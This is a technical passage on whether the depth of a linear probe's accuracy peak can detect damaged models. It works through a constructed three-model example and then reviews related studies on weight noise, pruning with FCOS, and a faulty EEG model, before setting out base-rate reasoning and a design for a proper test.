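The next table completes the constructed case. The task score is accuracy on four-option multiple-choice questions, so guessing gives 25%. The critical noise is for a topic label that probes can read almost perfectly at layer 16 in all three models. Activations are rescaled to a typical size of 1.

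| Reading | A, intact | B, damaged | C, early-computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated labels with a shallow peak | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Perplexity | 8.0 | 61 | 8.1 |
| Task score | 64% | 27% | 64% |
| CKA with A at layers 4, 8 and 16 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.98, 0.34, 0.25 | 0.85, 0.92, 0.96 |
| Score when A continues from this model's layer 4, 8 or 16 | 64, 64, 64% | 63, 29, 27% | 62, 63, 64% |
| Score when this model continues from A's layer 4, 8 or 16 | 64, 64, 64% | 28, 62, 63% | 60, 63, 64% |
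| Critical noise for topic, layer 16 | 12 | 3 | 12 |

Perplexity and the task score are enough to show that B is damaged. The swaps also show where the damage is. A can continue normally from B's layer 4 but not from B's layer 8, so the first failing layer is between 5 and 8. B can continue almost normally from A's layer 8, so B's last 24 layers are sound. CKA alone would have suggested that those layers were damaged too, because it stays low after the fault.

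No single check is enough to tell whether a model is damaged. C is the healthy model, for example, but its CKA with A at layer 4 is lower than B's. C's score also drops slightly when its later layers run on A's layer 4 hidden states, perhaps because those layers rely on a truth feature that A hasn't computed yet. But C's perplexity and task score are normal and its probe accuracy is high, which is all evidence against damage.

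A model could have a low, shallow peak on every label and still score normally on the task, for instance if it encodes the features nonlinearly. More flexible probes and further swaps might explain this result, but the peak wouldn't justify calling the model damaged.

### Has anyone tested peak position as a detector?

None of the studies discussed here tests whether the position of a probe's peak can detect damage, so none reports how often this method would miss damaged models or flag intact ones. An inverted peak is therefore a reason to run further tests, but it isn't enough to conclude that a model is damaged.

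The closest experiment with a language model is the weight-noise test by Liu and colleagues, who suggest using their probe as a warning signal for substantial degradation because it takes little compute. In this test, the probe's AUROC would have given no warning. A probe trained at step 200,000 had an AUROC of 0.751 on the most heavily damaged version of the model, which is within the range of 0.735 to 0.764 it had on eight undamaged versions. The probe combined all layers, so the experiment can't show whether damage changes the depth at which accuracy peaks.

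*FCOS* (Lu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses linear probes to find damaged layers in heavily pruned networks that classify radio signals. Extreme pruning sometimes made these networks collapse. Two copies with 99.1% of their parameters removed reached 55.5% and 46.5% accuracy, compared with 62.3% for the original. The method fits a probe after each layer and marks the layer as collapsed if its probe's accuracy is within a set threshold of the previous layer's. It then removes the marked layers and fine-tunes the rest.

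The resulting networks performed well. One lost only 0.46 points of accuracy after 95% of its parameters were removed. This is evidence that the rule works for pruning, but not that it identifies damage, because a layer can be redundant without being damaged. The rule would mark layers on the plateau of a healthy network, and it would miss a layer that makes accuracy much worse. In case B of the toy model, where accuracy falls from 69% to 64, 61, 60, 59 and 58%, a threshold of one point would mark the last three layers and miss the first two, which do the most harm.

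*Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* reports an early peak in a faulty model, though it was a model of brain-wave recordings, not a language model. The researchers had built it themselves. When they probed its output for imagined movements, the AUROC was 0.507, which is about chance. Probes at every stage showed an AUROC of 0.708 near the input and a loss of signal afterwards. The researchers traced the problem to a coding error in the input filters, which were meant to cover frequencies from 2 to 100 Hz but passed only those below about 0.7 Hz.

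The early peak correctly showed that later stages were losing a usable signal, but it didn't reveal the coding error, which was in the input stage, where the probes did well. At its best stage, the faulty model scored higher on this task than the five public models in the comparison, although the researchers had developed it partly on the same data.

Damaged models may be rare among those tested, so even a low false-positive rate can mean that most models with an inverted peak are intact. Suppose 60% of damaged models and 5% of intact ones had an inverted peak. If 2% of all models tested were damaged, only about 20% of those with an inverted peak would be damaged. If half were damaged, that share would rise to about 92%.

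A proper test would damage copies of each intact model in several ways and to several degrees, and choose the labels and the threshold on one group of models before testing on another. It would need a fairly large number of intact models, because even if none of 20 had an inverted peak, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as 14% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval). The test should also include perplexity as a competing detector, since peak position would be worth the extra work only if it detected damage that perplexity did not, or helped to explain the damage.
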